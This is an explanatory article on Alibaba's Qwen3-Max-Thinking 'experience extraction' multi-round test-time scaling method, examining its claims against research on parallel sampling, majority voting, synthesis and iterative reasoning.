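# Experience extraction in Qwen3-Max-Thinking: Alibaba's multi-round test-time scaling method

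## What Alibaba announced in January 2026

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a large language model that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, released on 26 January 2026. It came with a method for improving its answers by using more computation on each question. In each round, the system attempts the question several times, condenses the findings into a short record, and passes that record to the next round. Alibaba's Qwen team, which builds the company's language models, calls the condensing step "take-experience" in English and 经验提取 ("experience extraction") in Chinese. The team's technical description of the method is one paragraph, including five pairs of test scores, in a blog post on Alibaba Cloud's website.

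### Terms and tests

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A million tokens are roughly 750,000 English words, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Models* documentation page. Customers pay by the token, so researchers often compare the cost of two methods by counting tokens. VentureBeat reported that Qwen3-Max-Thinking cost $1.20 per million input tokens (for shorter inputs) and $6.00 per million output tokens at launch.

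The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both the text it receives and the text it has written. Qwen3-Max has a window of 262,144 tokens, according to TestingCatalog, which Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, estimates in *Qwen3 Max Thinking* to be about 384 A4 pages. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, so it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning takes up most of the space. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the model on a set of benchmarks, it wrote 86 million tokens, of which 79 million were reasoning.

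A trajectory is one complete attempt at a problem, including the reasoning and the final answer. Models pick each token partly at random, so a second trajectory on the same question may follow different reasoning and reach a different answer. Parallel sampling uses this variation by generating several trajectories independently. Aggregation then turns them into one answer.

*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) formalizes this. For a question Q, the system samples N trajectories R₁, …, R_N from a model with weights θ (the numbers set during training), and each trajectory Rₙ ends in a candidate answer aₙ. An aggregator maps Q and the trajectories to a final answer. It can return the most frequent aₙ, which is majority voting, or rank the trajectories with a separate scorer and keep the top one. The model can also read the question and all the trajectories and write a new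 answer, which is then a sample from p_θ(· | Q, R₁, …, R_N). Majority voting ignores the reasoning, so it loses any correct intermediate result in a trajectory that ends in a wrong answer, while a model that reads the trajectory can still use that result.

Alibaba's method is a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation while a model answers, without changing its weights, to get better answers. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes parallel scaling, which draws on several independent responses; sequential scaling, which refines a response step by step; and internal scaling, in which the model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the task. Alibaba's method combines these approaches. A reasoning model produces several trajectories at a time, and later rounds build on earlier ones. The company offers it as part of a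 "heavy mode", which uses many times the usual computation on one question.

Six tests come up repeatedly in Alibaba's two announcements of the model:

- GPQA: multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not easily turn up the answer.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE): expert-level questions from across the academic subjects; in a second version the model may use tools such as web search.
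- LiveCodeBench: competitive programming problems, to which the maintainers keep adding new ones that models are less likely to have met in training.
- IMO-AnswerBench: mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with short answers that a grader can check.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for secondary-school students.
- HMMT: the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, another contest for secondary-school students.

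Alibaba writes only "GPQA", but Deep News' *Alibaba Officially Launches! Qwen's Most Powerful Model Has Arrived* identifies the version as GPQA Diamond. *First-step Evaluation Report* describes GPQA Diamond as a subset of 198 questions with four options each.

### The release

Caixin's *Alibaba Sets Sights on ChatGPT and Gemini With New AI Model* (2026) dates the release to Monday 26 January and reports that business customers could use the model through Alibaba's API, while individuals could get trial access. The model has over a trillion parameters, according to Alizila, Alibaba's own news site. It handles text only. Artificial Analysis lists it as proprietary because Alibaba has not released the weights, so outsiders cannot run it on their own machines.

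In the technical post, the Qwen team reported scores on 19 benchmarks and called the results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That is a fair description of the table. Qwen3-Max-Thinking has the highest score on four benchmarks: C-Eval (a Chinese knowledge test), the November 2025 HMMT, HLE with tools, and Arena-Hard v2. On most of the rest, it trails at least one of the American models by a few points.

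The team also advertised two innovations. The first is adaptive tool use. Users of earlier systems had to choose a tool before each task, whereas Qwen3-Max-Thinking automatically searches the web, consults its memory of the user or runs code as needed during a conversation. According to the team's outline of the training, it first fine-tuned the model for tool use, then trained it further on diverse tasks with feedback from fixed rules and other models. The second innovation is test-time scaling, which Alibaba Cloud described as "surpassing Gemini 3 Pro on key reasoning benchmarks".

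Alibaba had used test-time scaling with this model before. In September 2025, while the model was still in training, Alibaba Cloud published *Qwen3-Max*, a post with a section on "Qwen3-Max-Thinking (Heavy)". The company credited a code interpreter and "parallel test-time compute techniques" with perfect scores of 100 on AIME 25 and HMMT, but did not explain the parallel techniques further. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that the model runs several solutions at once and picks the best one, which is only a reasonable guess. The site also reproduced Alibaba's chart, which shows the heavy version scoring 85.4 on GPQA.

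It is hard to draw conclusions from those perfect scores because they combine the code interpreter with parallel sampling, and Alibaba did not report what either contributed alone. A better method also could not improve on a score of 100. By January the finished model scored 98.0 on the February 2025 HMMT in the ordinary results table, so a contest at this level could hardly have distinguished one heavy mode from another. That is probably why Alibaba used other tests for the January comparison.

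In its September post, Alibaba attributed the gains to parallel sampling and the code interpreter. In its January post, it used parallel sampling as the baseline and presented a multi-round method as better for the same amount of compute. Alibaba does not specify whether this baseline is the September system or something simpler.

### The argument for heavy mode

Alibaba Cloud introduces the new method as an "experience-cumulative, multi-round test-time scaling strategy". The case for it comes down to four premises.

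1. Extra parallel trajectories are often redundant. The team writes that raising their number, N, "often yields redundant reasoning". It therefore limits N and spends the computation it saves on "iterative self-reflection".
2. Extracted experience lets later rounds skip settled conclusions. The take-experience step "distills key insights from past rounds", so that the model can "avoid re-deriving known conclusions and focus on unresolved uncertainties".
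3. Experience uses the context window better than raw trajectories do. The team claims "higher context efficiency than naively referencing raw trajectories", so that more of what earlier rounds found fits into the same window.
4. At about equal token use, the method therefore scores higher. The team reports that it "consistently outperforms standard parallel sampling and aggregation" with "roughly the same token consumption", by 2.0 to 3.4 points on five benchmarks.

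Alibaba gives numbers only for its claim about scores. It does not report how redundant the parallel trajectories were or how many conclusions later rounds avoided working out again, and it does not compare the method with a version that passes raw trajectories from round to round. So even if the method does beat parallel sampling by two or three points, the reason might not be the one Alibaba gives. Any second look at a problem might help, with or without a well-made record, or the baseline might have used a weak aggregation method. To distinguish these explanations, one would run the same number of rounds without the record, and again with the raw trajectories in its place, keeping the token budget fixed each time.

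The word "consistently" also warrants some caution. All five reported pairs differ in the same direction, but the results table has no heavy-mode figure for the other fourteen benchmarks.

The argument also assumes, though Alibaba does not say so, that the "known conclusions" are mostly right. Nobody gives the system the correct answer between rounds. After the first round, the known conclusions are whatever the model extracted from its own attempts, and a mistake that most of those attempts share will look exactly like a settled result. A later round that saves effort by not deriving it again also loses a chance to catch it. Skipping the derivation therefore creates both the saving in the second premise and the risk of entrenching an error, and five average scores do not show which effect is larger.

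The first premise has a milder tension, because redundancy depends on the question. A tenth attempt adds almost nothing when the model is right nine times out of ten, but when it succeeds once in fifty, attempts forty through fifty may well be the useful ones, provided that the aggregator can recognise a rare correct answer. The word "often" is consistent with this, but a fixed limit on N would not be, and the team does not mention whether N varies with the question.

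### What the paragraph leaves out

A team that wanted to repeat the experiment would find most of the necessary details missing from the text of the post:

- How many trajectories the system generates in each round, and how many rounds it runs. The baseline's N is missing as well.
- The prompt that extracts the experience, along with the length and format of the resulting record. "Experience-cumulative" suggests that each round adds to the record, though a system could equally rewrite it every time.
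- What the team trained the model to do. It may have trained the model specifically to extract experience, or it may simply instruct the finished model to summarise.
- How the system chooses the final answer: by a vote over the last round, by a synthesis, or by taking the last trajectory as it stands.
- How the team counted tokens. The total may cover only the tokens that the model writes, or also those it reads.

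The last item affects the claim of equal token use. Each trajectory in a later round takes the record as input, and producing the record requires processing the earlier trajectories. Counting only output tokens would omit all this input. The baseline's input tokens also depend on how it aggregates answers. "Standard parallel sampling and aggregation" could mean having a model read N long trajectories, which takes many input tokens, or counting votes, which takes none.

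The team also does not say whether heavy mode is available in Qwen Chat, the company's chat service, though it says that adaptive tool use is. Its sample code for developers turns on the model's ordinary thinking and has no option for extra rounds. A developer who followed that example would get a single trajectory, so customers could not easily check the reported gains themselves.

### How press accounts filled the gaps

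Several news reports of the launch gave more detail than Alibaba did. VentureBeat wrote that the method lets the model identify "dead ends", recognising that a line of reasoning is failing "without needing to fully traverse it". This differs from the mechanism Alibaba describes, which distils insights from past rounds after their trajectories have finished. Cutting a failing trajectory short would require a check while it is still running, and Alibaba mentions none. A record of findings could include failed approaches, so the idea of identifying dead ends is compatible with the method, but the reporter added it. VentureBeat also contrasts the method with generating 100 answers and picking the best, but the number does not come from Alibaba.

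VentureBeat also reports that GPQA scores "improved from 90.3 to 92.8", without mentioning that 90.3 is already the score with parallel sampling. A reader would naturally take 90.3 for the plain model's score, which is 87.4 in Alibaba's table.

The Chinese coverage embellishes Alibaba's account. 36Kr's *那个用半成品刷爆SOTA的Qwen3超大杯推理版,现在正式上线* (2026), republished from the outlet QbitAI, follows Alibaba's paragraph closely and gives the Chinese name of the extraction step. It adds that the model no longer wastes tokens on empty talk and returning to conclusions it has already reached, and that "reasoning efficiency" rises greatly. Alibaba's English posts make more cautious claims. They report better scores for about the same number of tokens, and explicitly mention efficiency only in the use of the context window.

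36Kr's Chinese article and Song's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance* both compare Qwen's heavy-mode score on HLE with tools to the ordinary scores of GPT-5.2-Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro. 36Kr makes the comparison in its passage on test-time scaling, so an attentive reader can infer that Qwen's score came from heavy mode, but Song's article doesn't mention that mode.

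Even Alibaba's own publicity blurs one point. In the Alizila article on Alibaba Cloud's site, the "past rounds" of the technical post have become "prior interaction rounds", and the raw trajectories have become "raw interaction histories". To most people an interaction is an exchange with a user, and the sentence then seems to describe a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. The rounds in the technical post are cycles of work on a single question, and the user takes no part in them. (Qwen3-Max-Thinking does have a memory of its users, but that is one of the tools.)

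A technical report might answer these questions, but as of early December 2026 none that describes the method has come to light. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) appeared in May 2025, eight months before the January announcement. When the later Qwen3.8-Max came out in August 2026, Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or a model card for it, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By April 2026, Alibaba Cloud's documentation listed the January model as legacy and advised against using it for new projects. Qwen4-Max has been the company's flagship since November 2026. SoyaCincau's *Alibaba Qwen4-Max AI* (2026) gives its context window as a million tokens, nearly four times the size of the window that the take-experience step was meant to save space in.

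## Parallel sampling and why extra attempts repeat each other

Alibaba Cloud's *Pushing Qwen3-Max-Thinking Beyond its Limits* starts from the premise that extra parallel trajectories are often redundant. Whether that is true depends partly on whether the system combines them by voting, scoring, or synthesis, in which a model reads all the trajectories and writes a new answer.

### Voting, scoring and synthesis

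Majority voting, also called self-consistency, picks the most common answer, even if most attempts disagree with it. With 16 attempts, five votes can win if the other eleven are split among different answers. A program must be able to compare the answers, so voting suits numbers or multiple-choice letters better than essays.

In best-of-N, a separate scorer, usually a second model trained to rate solutions, selects one of the attempts. A perfect scorer would pick a correct attempt whenever there was one, while a scorer that favoured the most common answer would do no better than a vote. Bay and Yearick (2026) place real scorers between these extremes in *When More Sampling Hurts*.

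Researchers often compare these methods with pass@N, the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.2 and eight attempts, pass@N is 83%. A user would not get this score without someone who has the answer key to pick out the correct attempt. Voting and best-of-N can only return an answer that one of the attempts gave, so neither can exceed pass@N. Synthesis can, because it can combine correct steps from several failed attempts. This seems to be rare. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), synthesis produced a correct answer on about 1% of questions where every attempt was wrong.

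Pass@N for a whole benchmark is the average of each question's pass@N. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* proves that putting the average p into the formula instead overestimates pass@N whenever questions differ in difficulty. The error can be large, as the next example shows.

### A worked example

Imagine a benchmark with three kinds of question. On 70% of the questions, which are easy, each attempt is right with probability 0.9. Another 10% are misleading: each attempt is right with probability 0.4 and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The remaining 20% are out of reach, and the model never gets them right. A single run then scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 67% on average. With more attempts, the expected scores are as follows (assuming that wrong answers to an easy question also agree with each other):

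| Attempts per question | Majority vote | pass@N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| 7 | 72.7% | 79.7% |
| 15 | 72.1% | 80.0% |
| 101 | 70.2% | 80.0% |

Voting improves at first because it corrects occasional slips on the easy questions, but then it gets worse. On a misleading question, the wrong answer has 60% of the probability, so a small vote sometimes picks the right answer by luck, but a large one almost never does. With unlimited attempts, voting accuracy is 70% and pass@N is 80%. Bay and Yearick prove that, in general, voting accuracy converges to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct as the number of attempts grows.

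Using the average p of 0.67 in the pass@N formula would give 99.96% for seven attempts, twenty points too high.

Extra attempts are redundant for different reasons, depending on the question. On an easy question, three attempts nearly settle the answer, and the fifteenth only confirms it. On a misleading question, sampling soon produces a correct attempt, and the system needs a better way to recognise it. When a question is beyond the model's reach, more of the same sampling achieves nothing. The model needs a hint, a tool or a different approach, and information from an earlier round could conceivably supply one.

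Real data show a similar split. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so voting mostly succeeded on problems where the correct answer won with less than half the votes because the errors were spread across different answers.

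The gap is smaller for stronger models on easier tests. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Llama-3-70B reached 97% by voting, while at least one of its 10,000 attempts was correct on 100% of the problems. The gap persists on harder tasks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested coding and tool use with up to 16 attempts and found that the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt kept rising while the gains from voting shrank. The gap remained even with GPT-5 as an outside judge.

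### How many independent attempts are 16 attempts worth?

Researchers often express redundancy as a correlation. Score every attempt on a benchmark as right or wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between two attempts at the same question. If ρ is 0, knowing that one attempt succeeded tells you nothing about the other; if it is 1, they always succeed or fail together. For N attempts with average accuracy p, the fraction that succeed has variance

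p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

Independent attempts would have variance p(1 − p)/N. Correlation therefore increases the variance by the factor in square brackets, and N attempts carry as much information as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 16 attempts and ρ = 0.3, this is 16/5.5, or about 3. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so even a million attempts would be worth only 3.3.

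Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, measured correlations between attempts of roughly 0.45 to 0.59 for three models on GSM8K. At those levels, 32 attempts are equivalent to between 1.7 and 2.1 independent ones. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller relative of Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Its single attempts averaged 79.2%, and a strict majority of 32 attempts was right on 81.9% of questions. Independent voters with the same accuracy would have scored almost 100%. Going from 8 attempts to 32 quadrupled the tokens but raised the effective number of independent attempts (N_eff) only from 1.55 to 1.67.

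These figures may support Alibaba less strongly than they appear to, because Bay and Yearick show that the correlation comes almost entirely from differences in difficulty. Two attempts at the same question tend to agree because the question is easy or hard for the model, even if the system generates them separately. In the worked example, the attempts at any given question are independent, yet ρ across the benchmark is about 0.61. Bay and Yearick therefore treat 1/ρ as a limit on how precisely repeated attempts can estimate a benchmark score. They keep this separate from the limit on voting, because the formula uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, while a vote also depends on whether the wrong answers match.

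ρ also doesn't measure whether the reasoning itself repeats. Two trajectories can reach the same wrong number by different routes, or follow the same route until one makes an error and their answers differ. Alibaba refers to "redundant reasoning", but these experiments establish only that outcomes are redundant. A method that reads the trajectories may get more information from two different failed routes than from two copies of one.

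### Reading the attempts instead of counting them

The most direct test of how much information a vote discards comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops language models. In *HEAVYSKILL*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model generate 8 or 16 independent trajectories. They shortened the trajectories to fit the context window, shuffled them so their order would not matter, and gave them to a second stage, usually run by the same model. They prompted the second-stage model to compare the lines of reasoning, treat agreement as a hint rather than proof, and solve the problem again if every attempt seemed wrong. The model wrote four syntheses per question, and the score is their average accuracy.

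OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking obtained the following scores on BeyondAIME, a set of mathematics problems harder than those of AIME:

| | 8 trajectories | 16 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run mean | 69.9 | 70.1 |
| Majority vote | 67.0 | 73.0 |
| Synthesis | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| pass@N | 86.0 | 91.0 |

With 8 trajectories, the vote scored worse than an average single run, which can happen when many questions are misleading. Synthesis recovered 12.5 of the 19 points between the vote and pass@8. The comparison somewhat favours synthesis, because its second stage uses extra tokens for reading and writing. But eight more trajectories raised the vote's score only to 73.0, so using those tokens for more votes would probably not have matched synthesis.

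Wang and colleagues write that their method consistently beats voting, but their own results contradict this. With 8 trajectories, voting scored higher for Claude 4.5 Thinking on BeyondAIME (66.0 against 63.3), for GPT-OSS-20B on the February 2025 HMMT (90.0 against 83.3) and for Qwen3-32B on the same contest (73.3 against 60.8). The Qwen3-32B result is weak evidence. The contest has only 30 questions, so a handful of them can reverse such a comparison in either direction, and the model's voting score dropped to 60.0 with 16 trajectories.

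Results on two of the tests that Alibaba uses were also uneven. On IMO-AnswerBench, synthesis raised Kimi K2 Thinking from a single-run mean of 69.1 to 77.2, but left Qwen3-8B where it was, at about 50. On LiveCodeBench it added 2.5 points for Kimi K2 and took half a point from GPT-OSS-20B. (The text of the paper credits GPT-OSS-20B with a jump to 85.5, but that is the share of problems on which at least one of the four syntheses was right. Their average was 69.2.)

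Other experiments support the idea that synthesis can recover a correct answer that only a minority of attempts reached. *PoTRE* (2026) isolates the tasks on which at least one attempt was right but a wrong answer was more common. Voting fails on all of these tasks by definition, while synthesis solved between 22% and 41% of them. In *Compute as Teacher*, synthesis departed from the majority answer on only 5–7% of questions, and was right in 82–86% of those cases. Training also helps synthesis. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers, to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter model to combine solutions. The model beat voting on all four test sets, and also beat selection by 72-billion-parameter scorers.

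The synthesiser can also make results worse, though Wang and colleagues found this to be rare. They sampled 10,000 problems, generated 16 trajectories for each with a 7-billion-parameter model, and grouped the problems by how many trajectories were right. When fewer than half the trajectories were right, synthesis corrected the answers to over 500 problems and left about 1,400 unsolved. When more than half were right, it kept the correct answer more than 98% of the time and did worse on about 30 problems.

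Wang and colleagues also repeated the synthesis, which is closer to Alibaba's method, although they did not generate fresh trajectories between iterations. They ran three models for up to four iterations, with eight outputs per iteration, and each iteration could read the previous syntheses. Average accuracy rose from one iteration to the next, but the share of problems with at least one correct synthesis among the eight fell substantially. The outputs had become less varied, and Wang and colleagues suspect that material from earlier iterations interfered with later ones. A system about to return its answer benefits from the higher average, but the loss of variety is a drawback if another round follows, because some problems no longer have a correct answer among the eight outputs.

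### Giving each attempt a different plan

Simple methods of prompting for more varied trajectories have not reliably improved voting accuracy. Yu and colleagues gave each of eight attempts its own prompt template, such as one that asked for algebra and another that asked for estimation. The correlation between attempts fell in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16% on average, but voting accuracy changed little, rising in some combinations and falling in others.

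Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried the same thing on 50 olympiad-level problems in a public competition. Eight ordinary attempts by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Mixtures of four strategies, such as trying small cases or working backwards, solved between 38 and 40. The alternative strategies were weaker on their own, which probably cancelled out any benefit from variety. The paper's correlation measure, ρ, does not support Nitarach's other explanation, that the attempts were already uncorrelated, because its formula gives −1/(N − 1) on every question where some attempts succeed and others fail, whatever the model did.

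Even using different models may not make attempts independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same N_eff formula to nine text-judging models from seven families and finds that their votes are worth about two independent ones.

*Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) coordinates the attempts more closely. A planner writes four solution outlines in one pass, so each outline can take the earlier ones into account. A reasoning model then writes a full solution from each outline. The system repeats this procedure 16 times to reach 64 attempts.

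Outlines can raise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds without improving any single attempt. Suppose each of four attempts succeeds with probability 0.2. If they are independent, at least one succeeds 59% of the time. If the outlines divide the possibilities so that no two attempts ever succeed together, at least one succeeds 4 × 0.2 = 80% of the time. Real outlines will fall well short of this, and the reasoning model followed its outline only about 70% of the time.

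Wu and colleagues tested the method on five mathematics benchmarks with two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. An untrained planner raised pass@64 by up to 6.7 points over independent sampling. A planner trained to maximise the chance of at least one success raised it by up to 13.4 points. On average, 32 planned attempts solved more problems than 64 independent ones, so a good part of the independent sampling was redundant, at least for these models.

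But all of these scores are pass rates, and Wu and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a delivered answer. On the AIME problems of 2024 to 2026, the untrained planner raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@64 from 53.3 to 57.8, while the accuracy of a single attempt stayed at about 25%. A user would benefit only if something could pick the additional correct solutions out of 64 attempts, most of them wrong. Variety for its own sake also did not help in *HEAVYSKILL*, where Wang and colleagues used the most diverse trajectories from a pool of 256 for synthesis and got results no better than with a random choice.

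### Discarding weak attempts

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes which trajectories get a vote, without altering the trajectories themselves. At each token, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The method calculates confidence from the most likely candidates, and confidence is high when the model strongly prefers one of them. It averages confidence over stretches of the trajectory, because an average over the whole trajectory can hide a short stretch where the reasoning breaks down. One version uses only the last 2,048 tokens. The system then keeps, for example, the most confident 10% of trajectories and gives the more confident ones more weight in the vote.

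On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.8% with single attempts, 97.0% with an ordinary vote over 512 trajectories, and 99.9% after filtering. Filtering this way saves no tokens, because all 512 trajectories must finish before the system can rank them. A separate online version generates 16 complete trajectories to set a confidence threshold, then abandons any later trajectory that drops below it, and stops sampling once the vote is nearly unanimous. It scored 97.9% with 84.7% fewer tokens than the full vote. Some press reports attributed this kind of check on running trajectories to Alibaba's method.

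Filtering by confidence can remove careless attempts from a vote, but it fails when the model's most confident attempts share a mistake. On the 2025 HMMT, keeping only the 10% of attempts with the most confident final stretch lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. For Qwen3-32B, the same filter raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 85.3% to 89.4% but made almost no difference on AIME 2025 or HMMT.

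### When more attempts still help

If a model answers a question correctly only once in fifty tries, it needs 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one correct solution. As a result, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once parallel sampling has solved the easy problems in a benchmark, each further one often requires exponentially more computation. Those attempts take a lot of computation, but they aren't redundant if a test suite or a proof checker can identify a correct solution.

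Without such a checker, voting soon stops improving accuracy. Yu and colleagues use four trial attempts to estimate the correlation between attempts, then choose how many to run. Their rule chose between 4 and 10 attempts and kept 96% to 103% of the accuracy of 32 attempts, using 25% to 44% of the compute. More attempts can be worthwhile on difficult tests. Fu and colleagues report that voting over 512 trajectories raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82%, but used 100 million additional tokens for 30 questions.

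Alibaba's premise is therefore sound for a system that votes, once it has about ten attempts at an ordinary question, but weaker for a system that reads the attempts. When the number of trajectories doubled from 8 to 16 on BeyondAIME, synthesis gained 3 points with GPT-5 Thinking and 5 with Claude 4.5 Thinking, so another round of reasoning would be a better use of the same tokens only if it gained more than that. Alibaba does not name the aggregation method in its baseline, and the results show that this choice matters a lot. With 8 trajectories, replacing a vote with a synthesis raised GPT-5 Thinking's score by 12.5 points, several times the 2.0 to 3.4 points that Alibaba reports for its whole method.

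## How experience is extracted and reused across rounds

Alibaba's second premise is that later rounds can skip what earlier rounds have settled. To do this, the system must sort several long trajectories into settled findings and open questions without knowing the correct answer.

Alibaba has not published a sample of the resulting record. Going by its description, the experience on a question is a text with these properties:

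- The system writes it from its own trajectories on that question.
- It is much shorter than those trajectories.
- It lists findings about the question and marks each one as settled or open.
- Every trajectory in the next round receives it as input.

The text has no further use once the system has answered the question. The least certain part of this definition is that the text marks findings as settled or open. This is based on Alibaba Cloud's phrases "known conclusions" and "unresolved uncertainties", which may describe the effect on the model rather than headings in the text. Other systems do use such headings. In *Atlas* (2026), an agent ends each work cycle by rewriting a short digest under "What we've established", "Ruled out" and "Open threads".

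### A reconstruction of the procedure

The procedure below is a reconstruction, because Alibaba has not published its algorithm. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) notes that the details of how frontier models implement heavy modes remain largely undisclosed.

Let Q be the question, N the number of trajectories per round, R the number of rounds and E(r) the experience after round r.

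1. Start with an empty record, E(0).
2. In round r, sample N trajectories from p_θ(· | Q, E(r−1)). Each one has access to the question and the latest record, but not to the other trajectories of its round.
3. Extract a new record, E(r), from the question, the old record E(r−1) and the N new trajectories.
4. After round R, produce the answer.

The procedure is ordinary parallel sampling when R = 1, and a single line of reasoning that the model periodically condenses into notes when N = 1. Alibaba's text directly supports the rounds, the limit on N and a record that accumulates. The reconstruction adds the assumptions that N is the same in every round and that older trajectories influence a new round only through the record.

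Two groups outside Alibaba published similar loops within weeks of the announcement. Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, start with an empty "knowledge list". In each round, they generate a few attempts at one problem, then add insights to the list. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Experiential Learning*, run up to five rounds, and a second model without access to the correct answers extracts experience from each round for the next one.

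A budget of 16 parallel attempts could become four rounds of four, or another split with the same product. The last column of this table assumes that an attempt without any record succeeds with probability 0.2:

| Rounds × attempts | Attempts without a record | Extractions before the last round | Chance of a correct attempt in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 0 | 97% |
| 2 × 8 | 8 | 1 | 83% |
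| 4 × 4 | 4 | 3 | 59% |
| 8 × 2 | 2 | 7 | 36% |
| 16 × 1 | 1 | 15 | 20% |

With four rounds of four attempts each, the system writes its first record from four failed attempts 41% of the time. That record can include correct intermediate results as well as any mistake the attempts shared.

Running 16 attempts in rounds takes more model calls than running them in parallel. For eight rounds of two attempts, Zhuang and colleagues count 16 attempts plus 8 reflection calls. To stay within the same token budget, a multi-round system needs fewer or shorter attempts. Alibaba's premise implies that later attempts will be shorter because they skip what earlier rounds settled, but the company doesn't report their lengths.

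Some evidence supports keeping N small. Zhuang and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini on 203 hard LiveCodeBench problems with two, four or eight attempts per round. In all three settings, the share of problems solved at least once levelled off between 78% and 82%. Given enough rounds, quadrupling the attempts per round therefore added at most a few percentage points.

### Choices at each step

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* describes any method of this kind with three functions. The first produces the initial state, the second turns each state into the next, and the third turns the final state into an answer. Alibaba's paragraph leaves much of all three unspecified.

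The record can contain experience before the first round begins. Bai and colleagues give the first round rules from a bank they built on other problems during training. If Alibaba did something similar, part of its gain would come from the bank rather than the rounds.

Within a round, all N attempts could receive the same prompt, or each could follow its own plan. In Zhuang and colleagues' procedure, the model writes a separate strategy for each attempt, such as working backwards or splitting the problem into cases. Their system also gives the model the best solution so far. Editing that solution gave higher accuracy than writing a new one from the knowledge list alone, probably because the working parts survived. This is mild evidence against relying on a short record alone, since the list evidently left out something useful.

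Extraction involves the most choices. Bai and colleagues process one trajectory at a time. Their extractor, an 8-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on 40,000 examples from DeepSeek V3.2, first judges whether the solution is likely to be correct. It then writes one rule in the form "WHEN … IF … THEN …". The rule describes a shorter route to the answer if the solution looks correct, or the warning sign and what to do instead if it looks wrong. Zhuang and colleagues have the model compare attempts, pick the best solution and record where the others went wrong.

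Systems also differ in how long they keep a finding. Zhuang and colleagues' system keeps adding to its list, and the model may delete at most one outdated entry per round. In Bai and colleagues' loop, each round receives only the experience from the previous round. The method in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) likewise writes a new summary each round. Of the three, only Zhuang and colleagues' system clearly fits Alibaba's term "experience-cumulative".

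Zhuang and colleagues compared recording what had worked with recording what to avoid. On AIME 2025, the warnings gave higher accuracy with both models they tested, so their knowledge lists consist mainly of "don'ts". AIME has only 30 problems, so the result may not generalise. If it does, a record helps mainly by keeping later attempts out of dead ends, whereas Alibaba emphasises conclusions that later attempts can build on.

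One of their case studies shows how the model uses such warnings. The problem was to turn one binary sequence into another by flipping bits in the order with the lowest total cost. The baseline had failed in ten independent attempts. In the first four rounds, the model also failed, using greedy methods that choose the step that appears to cost least at each point. By then, the knowledge list included the reason for the failures. The greedy programs never flipped bits that already matched, although flipping one temporarily can reduce the total cost. In round five, the model wrote a correct program that searched over the number of these extra flips, and its solutions stayed correct through round eight. Zhuang and colleagues chose this example because it went well, so it shows that the knowledge list can help but not how often it does.

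Across the problem set, o4-mini changed its strategy after 82% of failed solutions and 74% of correct ones. It seems to have been trying alternatives more than finishing partly resolved arguments, although the procedure encourages this by calling for new strategies in every round.

The system could choose its final answer by a vote over the last round, but in a four-by-four design that would give only four votes. A vote over all 16 attempts would give the first four, which had no record to draw on, as much weight as the last four. Madaan and colleagues need no vote because they make a single attempt in the last round and return it. Zhuang and colleagues vote over all rounds so far on AIME, and on programming problems they prefer the solution that passes the most tests the model wrote.

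Finally, a model may need training before it can use a record well. Bai and colleagues gave small Qwen3 models experience from earlier trajectories on the same AIME 2024 problems. Compared with no experience, this raised accuracy by 14.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and by 28.3% for one trained to use experience. For the 8-billion-parameter versions, the gains were 18.9% and 37.9%. Experience from unrelated problems generally lowered accuracy, so a longer prompt cannot explain the gains. These results are good evidence that findings about a problem help a model solve it, at least for small models. The experiment measured accuracy, not solution length, so it does not show that the models skipped any reasoning.

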